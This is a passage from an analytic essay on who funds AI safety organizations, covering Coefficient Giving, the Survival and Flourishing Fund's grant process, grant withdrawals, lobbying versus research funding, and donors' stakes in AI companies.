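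Good Ventures still has no staff, according to Stanford PACS, a university center on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organization's employees as mainly "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. They investigate and recommend grants, which are paid by other bodies, including the Good Ventures Foundation, a 501(c)(3) charity, and a 501(c)(4) organization. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four people on the board that governs the company where the grant staff work: Tuna, the chair; Moskovitz; Hassenfeld; and the chief executive, Alexander Berger. If the board decides by majority vote, Tuna and Moskovitz can block anything they both oppose.

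Moskovitz and Tuna have supplied most of the roughly $7 billion the organization has given away, though other donors gave more than $100 million on its advice in 2024 and over twice as much in 2025. GiveWell now has separate money and management, but the two organizations remain close. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's. GiveWell caps the support it takes from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving at 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017).

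Coefficient Giving's founders and many of its early employees sympathized with effective altruism. Berger told Smith that the label now carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from elsewhere, but that Coefficient Giving still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving told readers of the movement's online forum that this funding would continue. It is a patron that shares the movement's aims and hires some of its people, but it did not found the movement, since Giving What We Can is two years older than Good Ventures.

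### The first grants

The Future of Life Institute began in 2014, when the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others set it up to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute received almost 300 proposals, and in July 2015 *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

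Open Philanthropy, later the field's main funder, began as a smaller contributor to another organization's program. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records Open Philanthropy's part as $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. The institute had planned to give out about $6 million in that round, so the extra money apparently let it fund more of a list that its own reviewers had drawn up.

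MIRI had to wait longer for institutional funding. In 2012 Karnofsky posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it to donors. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, but said it did so "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date, which shows how little institutional money the field had attracted in sixteen years. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million in total, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

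Between the critique and the grant, Karnofsky came to think that advanced AI deserved much more attention, partly, by his own account, because of conversations with people in this community. This is the reverse of the influence that studies of channeling look for, in which funders change activists' minds.

### Nine organizations on the scale

The table places nine organizations on the scale of founding. They are well-known cases of different kinds, so counting them can't show what share of AI safety organizations were founded by patrons.

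| Organization | Began | Who started it | What existed before | Early money | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses | An online community | The Atkinses; Open Philanthropy from 2016 | Independent founders, one couple with money; later maintenance funding |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Tegmark, Tallinn and others | Older institutes with similar concerns | Musk's $10 million | Independent founders |
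| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | Jason Matheny and his team | A host university | $55 million from Open Philanthropy | Close to funder-conceived |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Buck Shlegeris and others | Researchers already in the movement | Open Philanthropy | Seed money for independent founders |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Remco Zwetsloot and Joan Gass | A similar fellowship run by Open Philanthropy | $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy | Seed money, with part of the idea from the funder |
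| Conjecture | 2022 | Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour | A volunteer research collective | Venture capital | Independent founders with investors |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Joep Meindertsma | Worried people, mostly unorganized | Its founder's and volunteers' time | Independent founder |
| Resolution | 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and others | Two research teams | $160 million from Coefficient Giving | Seed money for independent founders |
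| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | 2026 | Tsimerman | Nothing | $10 million from Coefficient Giving | Unclear |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the US government on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years as support "to launch" the center. Two years later, Open Philanthropy said its support had "incubated" the center. Jason Matheny, the center's first director, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy thought he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

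Matheny's founding team included Helen Toner, a former analyst at Open Philanthropy. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), an interview published in July 2019, she said she had spent the last six to nine months setting up the center, so the work began at about the time of the grant or shortly before. The interviewers disclosed that the center's biggest donor also funded them. Neither Toner nor Open Philanthropy names the person who first proposed a think tank. But the funder paid for the whole launch, one of its former employees helped carry it out, and there was no existing center for the funder to redirect. It is hard to see who else would have put up $55 million if Open Philanthropy had said no.

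Matheny, the founder whom Open Philanthropy considered essential to CSET, left for the White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy still gave the center another $38.9 million that August. By CSET's own count, the center received more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, mostly from Open Philanthropy, with some from the Hewlett Foundation and others.

The Horizon Institute places people with technical expertise in fellowships at congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a secondary source, lists $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and a further $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Zwetsloot, a founder of Horizon, had worked at CSET, which was also founded by its patron. Open Philanthropy had started its own technology policy fellowship in 2021, which suggests that the design of Horizon's program came partly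 from the funder.

Of the two technical labs that opened in 2021 and 2022, one was funded by philanthropy and the other by investors. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to deceive people, got started with help from Coefficient Giving, according to Smith. Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in thinking so, but it is hard to imagine who would have bought Redwood's early research. Conjecture, a London company, named among its backers the Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then also a major donor to effective altruism. Investors get a share of the company and expect it to earn money, so Conjecture fits the scale badly.

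PauseAI, the protest group, looks most like the groups in Nownes and Neeley's survey of founders. Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release made powerful AI visible to the public. The release alarmed him and he organized, much as Candy Lightner had after her daughter's death. He began with volunteers instead of a grant, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office that May.

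Resolution is the hardest case, because its founders were independent and one patron supplied its whole first budget. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, a small nonprofit, had started an organization called Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. Among them were Irving, who had been the institute's chief scientist, and Murfet, who had been head of research at Timaeus. They work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and want methods that give good reason for confidence in a system's alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence.

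In its launch post, Resolution set out its own research plan, aimed for 40 to 80 staff within two years, and hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving gave it $160 million in July, its largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution said that $108 million of this is the base grant and that the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start, and the grant was confirmed six weeks after the two organizations first talked.

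Resolution is far from funder-conceived if judged by what would have happened without the money. Its founders were already doing this research. They had considered joining an AI company but stayed outside partly because, as they put it, "we might need to yell". The grant mainly combined two existing teams and gave them a much larger budget. The founders also admitted that experienced researchers were scarce and that recruiting them might make it harder for others to start groups.

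Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million twelve days after its first conversation with him. The quick approval may mean that his plan was nearly finished when they first spoke, or that the funder already wanted such an institute.

### Founding organizations on purpose

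Karnofsky's 2015 essay advised funders to create organizations only as something of a last resort. Ten years later Coefficient Giving, the funder he had helped build, was hiring people to create them more often. In late 2025 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy grants and had earlier run MIRI, described a method he calls active grantmaking. The staff work out what organization would fill a gap, find a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it, adapting the plan to the founder's strengths and views.

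Some AI safety organizations exist because a funder thought of them and went looking for somebody to run them. Muehlhauser said his team had done this "multiple times in the past", with what he thought was great success. He didn't name the organizations. He was the grant investigator for CSET, but that doesn't show that he had it in mind.

Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, he contrasted active grantmaking with the "opportunistic" kind, in which a funder responds to the applications that arrive. He explained that nobody promising applied for most of what he wanted to fund, such as technology for verifying international AI treaties and better systems for reporting AI incidents. He thought nearly all the grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Tallinn's money, were opportunistic.

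In September 2026 the head of AI and biosecurity grants made this a general policy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that when an organization should exist and doesn't, "we consider it part of our jobs to help ...". Staff thought AI might transform the world within a few years, and that many new donors might soon need organizations to give to. They were also pressing existing grantees to make bigger plans. Redwood got more than $70 million for two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million for three years, more than double its support over the previous four.

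The same announcement launched Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for "philanthropic founders", entrepreneurs who care more about solving large problems than about profit. To find them, Coefficient Giving is also sending out talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals, and it sees employees of the leading AI companies as especially good prospects. Founders' projects must aim directly at catastrophic risks from AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants for the smallest grants don't need to have set up a legal entity, and founders may pay salaries high enough to compete for talent. For-profit companies can apply if they are public-benefit corporations, which commit themselves to a public purpose as well as to profit.

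Two smaller funders work at the earlier stages. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as an AI safety training organization, started giving seed grants in 2026. Halcyon Futures describes itself as both an incubator and a grant-maker. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the funding platform Manifund keeps up to date, lists their terms as of November 2026.

| Program | Size of grant | Period |
|---|---|---|
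| BlueDot rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | Not stated |
| BlueDot seed grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 6 to 12 months |
| Tailwind pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Halcyon nonprofit seed grants | Up to $3 million | Not stated |
| Tailwind seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| Tailwind scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not stated |

BlueDot's largest seed grant is the same size as Tailwind's smallest grant, and BlueDot offers to introduce its grantees to Coefficient Giving, the funder at the next stage. It also runs a five-day incubator in San Francisco, with up to $200,000 for participants whose pitches it backs. About 50 people had taken part by November, and they had raised more than $10 million from others. BlueDot's own money comes largely from Coefficient Giving, which gave it $25.6 million in 2025, more than a third of the $71 million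 that BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised. A founder could therefore go from a first idea to a staff of fifty with money from one main source.

As with any open call, these programs only fund a group, rather than found it, if the applicant already had the idea. Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see but welcomes other ideas, and suggests that some applicants would do better to join an existing organization. BlueDot has a similar list, though the ten projects on it in November were all about biosecurity.

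Only Halcyon reports long-run results. It counts 30 new organizations and companies launched, $500 million they later raised from others, and 200 career changes supported. These figures don't show how many of the 30 have closed, how many would have started anyway, or whether a few of them raised most of the money. Because AI safety has few large donors, the later funding may mainly show that Halcyon picks founders those donors also like.

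### The money in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's digest also estimates what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
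| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | About $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |

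The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. Both totals are rough, and some errors make them too high while others make them too low.

Some money is counted twice. If Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot and BlueDot gives the money to a founder, it appears in both rows. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund by November. The compilers think such overlaps don't change the broad picture, and the ones they identify are small. A larger distortion is that separate rows can include money from the same donor. Moskovitz is personally paying $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he also backs Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which a panel of evaluators distributes several donors'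 money. Longview mostly advises donors, so much of its total is other people's money too.

Several of the figures also cover more than AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund that also supports effective altruism groups and work on other catastrophes. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its causes, including animal welfare.

Published grant lists understate AI funding in 2026. In November, Coefficient Giving's public database listed 75 grants from its main AI fund in 2026, worth $240.6 million. It omitted the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman, which together come to at least $240 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT, had published no list of its AI grants, so its $250 million figure is a guess based on its announcements. Many of the 2026 figures are also commitments for several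 years, including Redwood's grant, which it will still be spending in 2028.

The trend in funding is clearer than its level. In 2019, when Coefficient Giving launched CSET, it was spending less on AI each year than on either global health or scientific research. It says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

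### Founded, enlarged or neither

Funders founded some of the movement's policy organizations. CSET is the clearest case and Horizon is a partial one. Muehlhauser's unnamed projects presumably count too, since his team works on governance. Washington think tanks need senior people, offices and years of salary before they produce anything, and Karnofsky thought funders were most likely to take the lead on projects with needs like these. The city also had few earlier AI policy groups that funders could redirect.

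Funders enlarged most of the technical research. MIRI, Redwood and the people who formed Resolution had their own ideas about what to study, but without large grants far fewer people would do this research, and many of the others would probably work at AI companies. This part of the field fits well with Walker's weaker claim, that patrons largely determine how many groups exist and of what kinds, but not with his stronger claim that groups arose at the patrons' bidding.

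Large patrons did not found or enlarge the movement's first online communities, and the first effective altruism groups formed without Good Ventures. PauseAI also began without the field's grants, and investors funded Conjecture's growth. The argument that AI might be catastrophic also came from the part of the movement that large patrons did not found, years before the largest donors acted on it.

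These proportions describe the field up to 2026. If Tailwind finds many founders for the projects on its list, organizations conceived by funders could become common within a few years, in technical research as well as policy. Since the public record rarely shows who had the idea for an organization, the best time to ask applicants is now, while they still remember whether they had the idea before they read the list.

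## How shared people and beliefs affect AI safety's tactics

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney in charge of its public policy work, including its grants on US AI policy. Watney had been running the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank he co-founded in 2022 that Coefficient Giving had funded from early on. Luke Muehlhauser, who was handing over the US grants, helped recruit him.

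Funders and activists share people most plainly when a grantee becomes a grant-maker, as Caleb Watney did. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), before the grant he had worked at the Mercatus Center, the R Street Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute, which all work mainly by publishing research and talking to officials. The grant therefore enlarged an approach he already preferred. His new job gives him a say in which other groups grow, and he describes the need as "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room", which is probably not how someone who organized marches would describe it.

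Funders also share people with the AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is now president of Anthropic, and her brother Dario is its chief executive. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025. He no longer decides on grants, but several people who do, including Muehlhauser, worked with him for years.

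### Choosing grants by simulation

Jaan Tallinn, who pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, lets people from the field make many of the funding decisions. Applications go first to about forty "Speculators" chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. Each can make small, quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. A group that receives one of these grants is guaranteed a place in the main round.

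Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a quick grant. This figure doesn't show how likely an applicant is to succeed. Suppose 500 groups apply, 150 get a quick grant, and the evaluators add 5 others. Then 97 percent of the 155 groups evaluated had a quick grant, but most of the selection happened before evaluation, when the other 345 groups were left out.

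About twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, then study the applications. Each estimates how much good the first dollar would do at each group and how quickly that benefit falls as the group gets more money. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the value of deferring to each Recommender. Software combines both sets of estimates and simulates many ways of dividing the money. The fund calls this the S-Process. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

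The result is close to letting each evaluator award some grants alone, which helps groups with a few strong admirers. If Tallinn gives three evaluators equal say over $300,000, a protest group that only one of them likes can still get up to $100,000.

Support for a group can come almost entirely from one panel, as MIRI's 2025 grant shows. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, among the six evaluators on the main panel. That panel accounted for only $46,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI. Almost all the rest came from a three-person panel that judged the same applications with a focus on freedom. So MIRI's leaders did not award the money to themselves, though they did judge the groups competing with MIRI for funding.

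Lightcone Commons, which began in July 2026, uses a similar method. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. Its fifteen evaluators include Habryka, Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. They rank the projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving. A donor with $10 million in the round would pay $200,000 of a $300,000 grant, and a donor with $5 million would pay the other $100,000. Evaluators receive a fee of up to 2 percent of the grants, or at most $900,000 in total on the $45 million expected in the first round.

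Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. A donor who follows their rankings is unlikely to choose moderate grantees, even if everyone involved knows one another well.

### Rivals as advisers

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, can refuse to pass a grant on, and in 2026 it refused some that the evaluators had recommended. It asked a panel of organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits were in dispute. According to the Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC drew the panel from groups it had funded or worked with, and especially wanted advice from those active in the same area as the grant.

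Those groups may want the same money. Nine organizations took part in the panel, and four agreed to be named. Three of the four were listed as grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund that same year. Counting matching pledges, the recommended grants were $492,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $875,000 for the research group FAR AI, and $1,039,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. SFC shares how many opinions were favorable and unfavorable, but only its staff and funders know who held them, so a group that lost its grant cannot find out whether a rival opposed it. SFC says the panel had no decision-making power, and that its own early messages describing a vote and a veto were a mistake.

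SFC also says it does not want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. The first condition would exclude hardly anyone in the field, but the second could cover a good deal of lawful protest, since a sign saying that AI may kill everyone is inflammatory even when the person holding it believes it. How far the rule reaches in practice depends on which grants SFC refused. Manifund reports that its handling of the round caused a backlash among some of the evaluators.

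On October 3, 2026, three days after announcing its grants, the fund withdrew one to John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. It said it had learned of public statements he had made that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a quick grant. This is only loosely an example of channeling, because the decision was not about his research or tactics. But other people who depend on the fund now know they can lose a grant over what they say in public.

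### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, organized eight briefings, and drafted a law requiring a license, with independent audits, for the most powerful AI systems. Three congressional offices accepted their edits to draft bills.

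These are inside tactics, which funders like, according to the channeling thesis. The center stood out because it openly asked for strict laws to prevent a catastrophe and was a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity. If funders were channeling here, they were steering the field toward milder demands and away from lobbying groups.

Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, blamed funders who prefer research to advocacy. Another former staff member gave a more mixed account. In that account, funders feared that one advocacy group would use up the time officials have for the whole cause, and that clumsy lobbying could make AI a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. Large funders also employed about four times as many academic researchers as people with advocacy backgrounds. But the center had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members early. People who knew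 the funders thought these mistakes mattered most.

The admission of mistakes is the most believable part, because people whose group has closed have an incentive to blame the funders. The same staff member estimated that between 1 and 15 percent of AI safety money goes to direct lobbying. Many such gifts are private, so no one knows the share with much precision.

Open Philanthropy did give $3 million in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4), which works on present-day harms as well as catastrophic ones. So funders were willing to pay for some lobbying. That group's broader and milder agenda or its more experienced staff could explain the difference, but the two grant decisions alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

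### Why funders prefer charities

Tax law gives ordinary rich donors a reason to avoid lobbying groups. Under the rules that took effect in 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity cannot deduct the first $25,000 and saves 35 percent of the remaining $975,000, so the gift costs her about $659,000. A gift to a lobbying group is not deductible, so if she spends the same $659,000 there, the group gets about a third less than the charity would. Many donor-advised funds and company matching programs will not give to a 501(c)(4).

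The law explains less about Coefficient Giving, which already recommends grants that a 501(c)(4) pays. Reputation probably matters more there. A charity's report on AI accidents offends few people, but a lobbying group that attacks a bill makes enemies in Congress, and if one funder pays for most of the group's budget, they will be that funder's enemies too. The funder must also consider the effect on its other grantees, including think tanks that need to be welcome in both parties' offices. The larger a funder's share of a field, the more it has to lose from any one group's behavior, whereas a small donor can support an abrasive group without being held responsible for the whole cause.

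### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy, including the welfare of invertebrates and wild animals and the possible sentience of digital minds. Groups tied to the rationalist community around LessWrong, such as Lightcone Infrastructure, also lost support. So did several Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation.

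Moskovitz explained on the effective altruism movement's forum that they had come to think of their money as nearly unlimited and had assumed that their other resources were too. On this account, an unusual grant uses up attention and reputation as well as money. He thought AI safety deserved more of those other resources. One critic replied that the abandoned subjects were the kind that had first attracted other rich donors, including Tallinn, so dropping them could shrink the cause's future funding.

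The withdrawal fits the idea that a funder moves a field toward respectable subjects by choosing what to pay for. But it also ended funding for conservative groups, which are respectable enough in Washington, so the funder must have been worried about embarrassment from more than strange ideas.

In 2025 Tallinn's fund recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure. When Moskovitz put his own money into that fund's 2026 round, he gave $785,000 to the foundation and $3,011,000 to Lightcone, the largest sum he gave any group in the round. He may have changed his mind about the two groups, but it seems likelier that he had always objected less to their work than to the attention they required of him. They probably required less of it when other people ran the process and put their names to the judgments.

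### Money for restriction and protest

Tallinn is one of AI safety's largest donors, and his priorities and grants suggest that money isn't pulling the movement toward cautious tactics. His published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with the power to veto AI projects, and off-switches. His fund backed the Center for AI Policy more than once. In 2025 it also recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and $516,000 for Encode, which also lobbies.

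Protest groups have also been getting more money. PauseAI US, which is separate from the international PauseAI organization, received several quick grants from Speculators in 2024 but nothing in the main round, and had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Since a group needs strong support from only one evaluator, either none of the twelve rated PauseAI US highly enough or Tallinn gave little weight to those who did. In 2026 the same fund recommended $1,017,000 of Tallinn's money and $480,000 of Moskovitz's for PauseAI Global, and $38,000 for its German branch. Together these were about 2.4 percent of the round. PauseAI US is not on that list, but it was recommended for $200,000 elsewhere, according to Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026).

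Some of the people who evaluate grants also protest. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Alexander as an evaluator. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, he describes joining a march against AI companies, where the marchers chanted as police escorted them down the street. He also says there that he will help evaluate the fund's grants again.

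Joep Meindertsma was organizing protests before the field's donors supported him, and Jason Matheny had run a government research agency before Open Philanthropy paid for CSET. The grants changed how many people each of them could employ, but funders did not persuade PauseAI to protest or Watney to write policy papers.

### Belief or selection

The tests for separating shared belief from selection give different answers in different parts of the field.

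| Test | What happened in AI safety | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applications | PauseAI US got nothing in the main round of 2024; most funders passed over the Center for AI Policy; SFC blocked some grants its evaluators wanted | Selection, though weak management is a rival explanation in the center's case |
| Would-be founders who never applied | Muehlhauser got few promising applications for the policy projects he wanted | Unclear |
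| Members who pay for their own work | PauseAI's volunteers chose protest | Selection |
| The funder's preference moves | Good Ventures left several areas in 2024, and the groups there kept their views | Neither complete agreement nor deference |
| A funder with other tastes arrives | Tallinn's fund offered money for lobbying and protest, and groups took it | Selection by the other funders |

The evidence for selection is strongest among groups that lobby for strict laws or protest. People wanted to do this work, asked for money, and got it late or from only one or two sources. PauseAI's volunteers, who had no grant to protect, chose tactics that most large funders were not paying for. Donors who spend their own money can be informative in the same way. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), an individual donor's comparison of many AI safety groups, listed PauseAI US and the Center for AI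 Policy among five top candidates. The donor's choices overlapped with those of Open Philanthropy, which had recently recommended a grant to Palisade Research, another of the five. But this is only one donor, and one who likes advocacy.

Shared belief better explains the think tanks' tactics. Watney and Matheny had been working through officials for years, and nothing suggests they wanted to do anything else.

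A shortage of good applications for policy projects might mean that few people in the field want to do policy, or that people who would do it found no suitable jobs to apply for. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience wanted to move into AI safety but reported finding only one or two suitable jobs in up to a year of looking. If there are many people like this, the field lacks lobbyists because it has not paid for them.

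Good Ventures' withdrawal is the closest thing to an experiment. If the defunded groups had been shaping their work to get funding, some of them should have dropped the subjects Good Ventures objected to, to win the money back. Lightcone instead found other donors and started its own grant program. This is consistent with people holding their views for their own reasons, but groups that quietly changed course or closed would be much harder to notice.

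There is less sign of pressure. The closest cases are the withdrawn grant and SFC's rule on inflammatory work, both from autumn 2026. The rule's main effect may be that groups decide not to send some messages, which a list of grants would not show. Comparing PauseAI's slogans before and after its grants would be an easy way to look for this effect.

### Donors whose money comes from AI companies

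Some AI safety donors own part of the companies that their grantees want the government to regulate. The studies of channeling mostly concern foundations whose fortunes did not come from the businesses their grantees opposed. The Ford Foundation, for example, did not own the segregated businesses that civil rights groups were boycotting.

Tallinn led the investors when Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic also invested. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI grants. Some grant money comes from AI companies and philanthropists together. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters of a research fund, along with Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences.

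Owning shares in an AI company can influence even an unselfish donor's grants. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of these shares and plans to give all of it away. A proposed safety law would cut their value by 10 percent, or $100 million. She is considering a $5 million grant to a group lobbying for the law, which she thinks would raise its chance of passing by two percentage points. The grant would also reduce her future giving by $2 million on average (2 percent of $100 million), for a total cost of $7 million. A donor without shares would pay $5 million for the same result, so she may fund less lobbying against the company than that donor would. Grants for policies that help the company cost her less than their face value, because they raise the expected value of her shares.

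Some people in the movement suspect that this is why the Center for AI Policy ran short of money. The record contradicts the simplest version of that suspicion, because the donor who led Anthropic's first round also supported the center through his fund. Perhaps he thinks the danger is so great that the extra cost hardly matters. Another reason is that he leaves much of the choice of grants to others, though he picks those people. A subtler version of the suspicion is harder to dismiss, because donors who know the companies' leaders, and invested because they trusted them, may sincerely think that strict laws are premature.

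In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures will, by default, donate all their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. It said this is meant to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies the policies would affect. According to Manifund, the foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

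This removes most of the extra cost in the example, since a fall in the share price no longer shrinks the funder's own budget. Some cost might remain, because Coefficient Giving cares about malaria and was already supporting the charity. If it gives less cash for nets because the shares are paying for them, a fall in the share price will still cost it something. To avoid this, it would have to ignore the shares when it sets its malaria budget. The policy covers what Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures buy, which is separate from Moskovitz's own 2021 investment.

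The Astralis Foundation, which raises money in Europe for AI safety work there and in Asia, has a stricter rule. It accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, and none of them dominates. The rule excludes what may become the field's largest new source of money.

Anthropic's staff are a source of funding for AI safety. The company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, other employees have promised shares worth billions of dollars, and the company has said it will match staff donations. These gifts will be much easier to make now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Not all of the money will go to AI safety, but some of the donors joined the company because they were worried about AI.

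Employees who sell their shares before giving remove the financial conflict. But they chose to work at an AI company, and most of them presumably think that a careful company at the frontier does more good than harm. Their grants may reflect that belief for decades after they sell. Grants from a fund whose donors had all been PauseAI volunteers might reflect the opposite belief for just as long. Astralis's rule excludes the people themselves, so it addresses their beliefs as well as their shares.

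### How many independent funders there are

A group that loses one funder needs to know whether the others will judge it differently. Manifund lists thirteen funders for 2026. Because one of them is so much larger than the rest, they are about as concentrated as three funders of equal size would be. (This is a standard calculation: square each funder's share of the total, add the squares, and divide one by the sum.)

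Even three may be too many, since the same people donate and judge grants in several places. Moskovitz's money reaches the field through Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn's through the last two. Soares, Mowshowitz and Alexander have each evaluated grants for both of those. Habryka and Caleb Parikh, another Lightcone Commons evaluator, helped write Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023), an account of 327 grants made by the Long-Term Future Fund. The head of that fund's successor is also a Lightcone Commons evaluator. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety program.

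When funders are this closely connected, a second approval may add nothing. In one of its earlier rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund worked alongside Lightspeed Grants, which also drew on Tallinn's money. If Lightspeed recommended a group that already had a quick grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that grant counted toward the recommended amount.

Rejections are more serious when funders rely on the same opinion, because they will all make the same mistake. A good proposal that one of them turns down may then not get funded elsewhere.

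The funders do disagree, however. Muehlhauser said in 2026 that he did not recognize many of the groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, and that in some cases he knew things that made him doubt the grant. Some of the groups that Good Ventures dropped in 2024 survived on Tallinn's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also offers part of its money as matching pledges, which a group collects only if it finds other donors. Of MIRI's $1.6 million in 2025, $1.4 million was on those terms. This gives groups a reason to look for donors outside the circle, although many of the donors they find will probably be inside it.

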